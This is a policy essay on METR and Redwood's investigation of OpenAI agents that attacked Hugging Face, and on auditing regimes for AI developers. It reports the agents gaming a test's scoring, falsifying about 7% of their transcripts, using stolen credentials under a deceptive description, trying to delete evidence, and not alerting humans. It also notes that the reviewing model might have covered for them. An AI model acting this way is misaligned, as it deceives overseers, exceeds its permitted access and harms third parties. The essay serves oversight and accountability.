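On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It had chosen them by searching for known signs of the intrusion, a method that could miss anything OpenAI did not know to look for. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the main message board. They warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

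The investigators then sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data, but offered to proceed without it if they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the full data would take substantial extra time to assemble. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had put the existing data together.

On that visit they tested how complete the data were. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to its author in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. Because the sample was so small, that result is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for some it had missed, it estimated that the transcripts covered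 roughly 30% of the activity.

OpenAI then offered a larger set of transcripts, and the investigators returned on 15 and 16 August. This time a simple search had picked out the agents that used the message board, which left OpenAI less room to choose what to share. Including the earlier set, the investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts. They drew 100 fresh messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. For six more they found the likely agent but not the action, and for one they found neither.

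Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages. A sample with one failure in 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%, so by itself it supports only "at least 95%". Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that their data covered a little over 90% of what those agents did on the board.

This test can show whether two sets of records match, but OpenAI supplied both. Suppose the spice importer gives an auditor a delivery book and access to its warehouse. The auditor picks 100 entries from the book and finds the right jar for 99 of them. The warehouse closely matches the book, but the auditor would not learn of a delivery that the importer had left out of both.

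The investigators had some protection against this. They looked through the rest of the storage area that held the board with an OpenAI researcher and saw no sign of further conversations. They did find that some agents had communicated elsewhere, though probably not much. They also had one check that did not depend on OpenAI. The transcripts showed agents losing access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it shut them out.

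### Evidence that the agents could alter

The agents had altered some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, misreported something an agent had done. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot, and seemed intended to fool the test's automatic scoring rather than a human reader. But the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more skilful ones.

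The investigators had similar doubts about the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and by then agents had enough control over the system that they could have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and thought it unlikely that the copy had changed in any important way. But they could not check, because they had no transcripts from the final days before OpenAI made the copy.

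A chain of custody normally protects evidence from tampering by the people who handle it. In this incident, the agents under investigation could also access the evidence. A developer could reduce the risk of tampering by copying each record, as it is created, to a system that its agents cannot change.

The investigators learned of the successful alterations only on their third visit. If they had kept to the two days originally planned, they would have published without knowing that some of their evidence was false.

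### A participant as the reader

Three people had six days on site, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 of them.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. Copies of it searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them, and summarised the most striking examples. The summaries alone came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

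Wijk and colleagues say their findings are limited by GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes, some of which they took a while to notice. For example, the model left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and one copy reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception also missed the altered records.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also too sympathetic to the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

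Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as unwanted, and reading about this might have encouraged it to cooperate again. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have noticed any. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the work a "slop-vestigation".

The investigators needed AI to cover this much material, so the objection is mainly to the choice of model. A model from another developer could have reread a random sample of the transcripts, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. OpenAI might have refused to send its secrets to a competitor, but a model with published weights could have run on OpenAI's own computers.

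### Whether this was independent

In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) suggested that OpenAI might have limited the audit, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the audit's terms and provided data on only one week. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios also described the outside investigation as incomplete and limited in scope.

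OpenAI nevertheless cited the METR and Redwood report, among other documents, in its reply to 23 questions from a congressional group led by Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House. Casar's office called the reply insufficient and objected that OpenAI had not released the logs. The report was confined to seven questions, so it was bound to leave some of the 23 unanswered, but a company can still use such a report to suggest that outsiders have already looked into the matter.

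The more general objection is that OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, held the evidence and could redact the result. It could also decline to invite METR after the next incident.

Wijk and colleagues concede much of this. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They accepted the trade-off because METR depends on good relations with companies and because they did not want to punish a company for voluntarily sharing damaging information. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions except where noted in the text.

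The investigators can also point to their findings in their defence. Early reports had described agents stealing the answers to a test. The investigators found that the agents had worked out the answers within hours and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had got the answers. This makes the incident more worrying, since the agents were trying to hide cheating from the scoring system. The investigators also found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

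OpenAI allowed all of this to be published, although it was unflattering. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's own report contains almost no verbatim reasoning by the models. If METR had refused the terms, the public would have had to rely much more heavily on that report.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the investigation as a third-party assessment of the models' behaviour that informed the company's own analysis. It also says OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI tripled their time on site, supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine researchers in some depth. Platformer notes that no rule required the company to grant this access or to publish so much detail.

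The investigators had the most freedom within the seven questions, and their answers to those deserve a good deal of trust. The terms did more damage by leaving other questions out. Nobody from outside has used this access to judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner, which may be the most important question for the company's customers and others on the internet.

### How the United States investigates air accidents

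The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American government agency, investigates civil air accidents without needing the manufacturer's permission. The law allows its staff to enter the site, examine the wreckage and flight recorders, and demand records and testimony. The NTSB also decides for itself which questions to pursue.

The manufacturer still takes part, usually as a "party" to the investigation, because the NTSB needs engineers who know the aircraft. Those engineers join the groups that gather facts, under the direction of NTSB staff, but the company may not send lawyers or insurers to represent it. A party can propose findings at the end, but NTSB staff draft the report, including the analysis. In major cases, the board's members vote on the report and the probable cause. The agency also publishes much of the factual evidence, which lets outsiders dispute its reasoning.

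A party to an NTSB investigation can lose its privileges if it breaks the rules. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters non-public information about the investigation of a panel that blew out of one of its aircraft that January. The NTSB stopped giving Boeing the information it was producing and said it would subpoena any records it needed. In OpenAI's case, the investigators depended on the company, which could have cut them off.

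Even an investigator with legal powers cannot obtain evidence that does not exist. Boeing told the NTSB that it could find no records of the factory work in which staff had removed the panel. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers' expertise, and a manufacturer that expects lawsuits has a reason to steer what its engineers contribute. The manufacturer can therefore influence the facts, but it has no right to edit the findings.

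The NTSB commonly takes a year or more to publish a final report, which is slow by the standards of AI, but it usually publishes a short preliminary report within about a month. METR and Redwood published their report four weeks after their agreement with OpenAI, and it is closer to a preliminary report. The NTSB would have gone on to find the cause after publishing a report of that kind.

### METR's own proposal

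On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a fuller investigation would involve. It wanted AI companies to log every incident in which agents act against human intent and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 such incidents across the main developers.

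Six of the seven questions at OpenAI closely resembled ones in this proposal. The largest omission was the cause. METR wanted to know whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the reason for it. The access also fell short:

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
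| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, some with gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Ideally, retrain without parts of the data to see what changes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The first row matters most for anyone who wants to check the findings. OpenAI said in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted it from research access, so its own researchers could not run it either. That was a reasonable precaution after a break-in, but investigators can learn little about why the model misbehaved if nobody may run it. The model is like the third part of a food sample. OpenAI could let outsiders use it on an isolated computer.

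METR accepted in its proposal that a narrower investigation could come first and give the public basic facts quickly. The Hugging Face report fits that description, but its weakness as a first stage is that OpenAI had not committed to a second. The pilot that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI that summer addressed a different question.

Preparing for an outside investigation can also uncover further incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. While gathering material for METR in August, it found a fourth in a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, according to SecurityWeek.

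### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. Korbak, METR's main technical contact at the company, said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. OpenAI told Wang that her offence was reading an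 executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive within minutes.

They believed the real reason for their firing was their work on safety. Korbak had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

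OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

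Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats to disappear. Korbak said OpenAI accused him of dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels".

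The two accounts could both be partly true. Korbak could have been doing his job but using a channel that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI could also have enforced a genuine rule more harshly against people who criticised it. The disappearing messages do not settle the matter, since people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks. Outsiders have no good way to decide, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation.

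The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company not to use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside assessments. OpenAI replied that it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, KJZZ reports. Their warning that former colleagues would be afraid to speak is harder to test, because an evaluator cannot measure how often employees avoid a conversation.

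According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the letter also asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Before starting work, an evaluator could insist on a written list of approved channels and a promise that nobody will be punished for answering its questions through them. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo has rules on whom Apollo may approach, but a rule protecting employees who answer would do more to encourage candour.

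## How the law requires audits and holds auditors to account

As long as audits of AI companies are voluntary, an evaluator has to negotiate every protection, including any for employees who talk to the evaluator. A law could require both the audit and those protections. But even a compulsory audit can fail if the auditor does its job badly, as happened with a French maker of breast implants.

### The PIP breast implants

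Surgeons gave about 300,000 women implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). European law let PIP sell them only after a "notified body" had assessed the company. Notified bodies are mostly private certifiers that a national government has approved for the job. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, which assessed it from 1997 until 2010.

TÜV Rheinland had to examine the design documents and check that PIP's quality system would produce implants matching the design. It did not routinely have to test the implants. The design specified an approved medical gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and its paperwork. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had ordered them to do this.

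French regulators uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. A criminal court convicted Mas in 2013 and treated TÜV Rheinland as one of those he had deceived. PIP was insolvent by then, so women who wanted compensation sued the certifier.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient. The EU Court of Justice recorded in its judgment, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), that the certifier had made eight visits in about ten years, all announced. It had never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

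The court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But if it has evidence that a product may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to find out. The court added that certification exists to protect patients, but that each country's law determines when a careless notified body must compensate them.

National courts reached different conclusions. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and ordered provisional payments of €3,000 to each of more than 1,600 women. An appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015, but France's highest court annulled the appeal court's decision in 2018. In 2021, more than a decade after the fraud was discovered, the Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been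 negligent.

The duty to react to warning signs has limited force, because an auditor that checks very little will find few of them. TÜV Rheinland could have compared the amount of approved gel that PIP bought with the number of implants it sold, but under the EU court's ruling it had to do so only if it had a reason for suspicion.

### Accreditation, inspection and liability

The law has three main ways to make auditors more reliable, and each deals with a different failure. One is accreditation, which tests an auditor's competence before it starts work. TÜV Rheinland had official approval throughout, but that alone did not protect PIP's customers. Certification did not protect Gujarat either, since all the auditors who reported false passes there were certified.

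The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, to inspect auditors' work. Its inspectors pick some of an audit firm's completed audits and examine the evidence behind them. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A similar inspector could have noticed that TÜV Rheinland never looked at PIP's invoices, even without knowing about the fraud.

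Liability makes a careless auditor pay for the harm, which can compensate victims and deter carelessness. But it takes effect only after people have been hurt and can prove fault. It also deters an auditor only up to the amount the auditor can pay. If an evaluator with $20 million misses a danger that causes $1 billion of damage, it can pay at most $20 million plus whatever its insurer covers.

After the PIP scandal, the EU changed how certifiers are supervised and what checks they perform. Teams that include experts from other countries now help to assess notified bodies. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a notified body must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of its products. A manufacturer could still use the wrong silicone for up to five years before such a visit, but it would not know in advance when to hide it.

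### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer chooses the auditor and must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. By a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 suggests discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool. The only direct consequence is that applicants and their lawyers can read the figure.

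Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it, because the law applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does.

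The city's consumer department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and it received two in the first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of this enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500, and each day of use can count as a separate violation, but an employer that expects an embarrassing ratio has little reason to publish it if almost nobody checks. No city body licenses or inspects the bias auditors.

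### The EU's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has been more successful at getting companies to commission audits. The Act applies to online services of all sizes but requires audits only of "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for a yearly independent audit of how well it meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates. The companies choose their auditors, and most chose the large accounting firms for the first round, published in late 2024. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, a specialist firm.

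The independence rules ban fees that depend on the audit's result. An auditor also may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters it is auditing in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It may audit the same platform for no more than ten consecutive years, which is still long enough for it to worry about losing a client. No agency has to accredit the auditor.

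The auditor gives a verdict on each duty and an overall opinion, which may be positive, positive with comments or negative. One negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that met 49 duties out of 50 would get the same overall opinion as one that met ten. The number of negative opinions is therefore a poor measure of how well platforms are behaving, and readers have to look at the separate verdicts.

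If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to write an "audit implementation report" explaining how it will carry out each recommendation or, if it refuses one, why and what it will do instead. The European Commission can then hold the platform to this written position. An adverse opinion carries no fine by itself, but the Commission can investigate a breach and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It issued its first such fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, after an investigation it had opened before the first audits existed.

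### The rules for AI developers

American lawmakers have copied parts of these systems. In almost every measure so far, the developer selects its own auditor:

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who selects the auditor | Who supervises the auditor | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | The developer | No licensing body | Publication; the attorney general may seek penalties |
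| California's laws | Enacted; audits optional | The developer | A state agency, through a registry | The auditor proposes remedies; no automatic penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; no audit required | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU code of practice | In operation for signatories | The developer | No licensing body | The developer revises its risk assessment; the Commission can demand changes |
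| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | The committee sees that the developer fixes the fault |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | The developer, from licensed bodies if it is very large | The Commerce Department | A written response; an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Discussion draft | The developer | The Commerce Department, by registration only | A judge may suspend the model |

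### Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require AI developers to hire auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

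McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written while the bill awaited signature, explains that the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other beyond payment for the audit, and that the payment may not depend on the results. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety.

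The ban on other financial interests could disqualify some current evaluators. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which looks like a financial interest in the ordinary sense. METR's free use of companies' models is harder to classify, since METR receives something valuable but has no stake in the developer's profits. A company that hires either will need to know before 2028 whether the ban applies.

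According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. This is much better than a contract that lets the developer decide what to share, although the two sides may still disagree about what is "reasonably necessary".

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. So a developer cannot withhold a report because the findings are bad, but it gets to prepare the public version.

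Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden says it covers compliance with the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that limits it to the section on frontier AI frameworks, which are the safety policies developers must write and publish. On the narrower reading, the auditor would not have to check whether the developer had reported its safety incidents.

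On either reading, the audit mainly tests whether the developer does what it promised. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the test as whether the developer has "substantially complied". If the spice importer's policy were to test one jar a year, an auditor could confirm that it had done so and leave customers no safer. TÜV Rheinland's work had a similar weakness, because PIP's quality system looked sound on paper. The Illinois auditor can at least recommend improvements. The law doesn't require the audit to reach any particular AI Assurance Level, so two companies could both comply even if one's audit was much deeper than the other's.

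### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and describe how they use outside evaluators, but a developer that barely uses outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

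California has since begun to regulate auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes as the first American rules on who may audit AI. From January 2029, one of them, AB 1405, allows only registered auditors to check compliance with state law. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. Auditors who break these rules can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general.

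The registry will let the public report misconduct by an auditor. But it does not provide for anyone to repeat an auditor's tests, so the state will depend heavily on complaints, as New York City does. The rules also apply only to audits of compliance with state law, so they probably would not cover Accenture's current work testing models for Anthropic under a private contract.

Legislators weakened one of the independence rules in AB 1405 before passing it. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show. An auditor who hopes to work for Anthropic after auditing it, for example, still has a reason to be lenient.

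The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organization" (IVO), for auditors that show the state they have expertise in assessing AI risks. Under an earlier version, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case.

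The final version gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit, but dropping the presumption was probably wise. With it, a lenient certificate would have given a developer strong protection in court, and developers would have looked for auditors willing to provide one. Under such a rule, TÜV Rheinland's certificates would have protected PIP until somebody exposed the fraud.

Newsom then ordered officials to speed up both laws. The criteria for IVOs are due by May 2027, and the date for the registry is December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). On 18 November, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), he released recommendations from a panel of four experts, who want the state to require independent testing throughout a model's training, development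 and use.

The panel would also license auditors and let the state revoke their licences. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel suggests considering whether officials, rather than companies, should assign evaluations to auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

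The panel also suggests funding public computing with a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, which could work against these recommendations. If the state required only a minimum amount of auditing, the surcharge would make any further auditing more expensive. A levy on revenue or computing would not discourage audits in this way. None of the recommendations is law, and legislators can start proposing bills when they return on 7 December.

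### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

A company that signs the code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for serious risks before release, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outsiders if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find a qualified evaluator. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so a company might have a legitimate reason to use the second exception. A company that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

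Signatories to the code must also give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. MINT Research reports that AVERI, an institute that works on audit standards, reads the code as already requiring adequate access, information and time.

The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, but nobody licenses the evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand changes to a model, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has to take an evaluation's result into account in its own risk assessment, which it sends to the AI Office, but a poor result does not automatically trigger any of these measures.

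### The White House accord

The federal government has so far sought promises from AI companies rather than legislating. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

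Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so the audit has the same weakness as the Illinois audit. The four commitments also don't include publishing the report, so the public might never see a bad one.

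At a later meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that hired its auditor on the last permitted day would have at most a month of the auditor's work to show its board. The early dates are still useful because they come almost a year before the first Illinois audit can begin. The accord also states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

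### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much stricter scheme in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides larger developers into two groups by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test reflects risk better than revenue alone, because a company can build a powerful model before it has many customers. A start-up that spent $2 billion and earned $100 million would need an audit under this bill but not under the Illinois law.

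Large developers would have to hire a third party each year to check that they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. In the importer's case, the IVO could object that one jar a year is too few.

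Under the bill, risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large both are. An IVO would therefore need to estimate the benefits as well as the danger, and a company could defend a considerable risk of disaster by predicting great medical advances. The criterion is so loose that two competent IVOs could easily disagree without either making a measurable mistake.

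The reporting rules are better designed. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The process would then run to a timetable:

1. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about each recommendation.
2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
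3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Officials who think a redaction goes too far could have the Commerce Department review it against the full text. An IVO that later decided its favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to report it, a rule similar to the lapsing certificates that Brundage and colleagues proposed. The department could also order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't specify how often, and occasional checks would give an IVO less reason to be careful than a published rate of one in five.

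If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. For less urgent faults, the bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but a company that responds and rejects the advice faces no fine. The department's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that has promoted IVOs, supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses early.

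An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it showed that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the company did not carry out. This exception rewards honest warnings, which few other arrangements do. It may also tempt IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, making the important ones harder to find.

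The bill would bar lawsuits against a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. The claimant would have to prove that misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". A negligence claim like the one that succeeded in Paris would fail.

The argument for immunity is that many evaluators might otherwise refuse the work, because few could survive even one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster. Capping their liability and requiring insurance to cover it would also solve that problem, and it would give insurers a reason to check how carefully the IVO worked. Under the bill as written, a careless IVO risks losing its licence and reputation but hardly any money.

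LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought related AI measures might reach a vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that their approach to AI is still unclear.

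### Anthropic's draft and the argument over licences

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own AI safety bill. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI developers. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model but could not suspend it itself.

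Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would also override state rules on third-party audits. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York under federal control. If Congress passed either bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never take place in their present form.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and preferred parts of it, including the provisions on evaluators' access to information, to the FRONTIER Act. But he objected strongly to registration without licensing, writing that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

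Opponents of licensing worry that it would create a shortage of auditors. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the newsletter writer amuse imagines a country where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. The worry is reasonable in a field this small, but it applies less to the FRONTIER Act than to a system that requires approval before every launch. A bad assessment would not block a release unless the danger was imminent. Very large developers would also have at least a year to hire an IVO after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. But if that IVO remained the only one, some developers could struggle to meet the deadline.

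The same newsletter reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic representative, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself because he thinks private audits are not enough. Government review would prevent a company from choosing a lenient reviewer. But the government would have to recruit from the same few dozen organisations as everyone else, and a White House that disliked a company could pressure the reviewing agency.

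Bullock is right that a regulator needs to be able to revoke an auditor's licence. But the race to the bottom he describes could continue among licensed auditors, because the developer would still choose between them, as PIP chose its approved certifier. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors.

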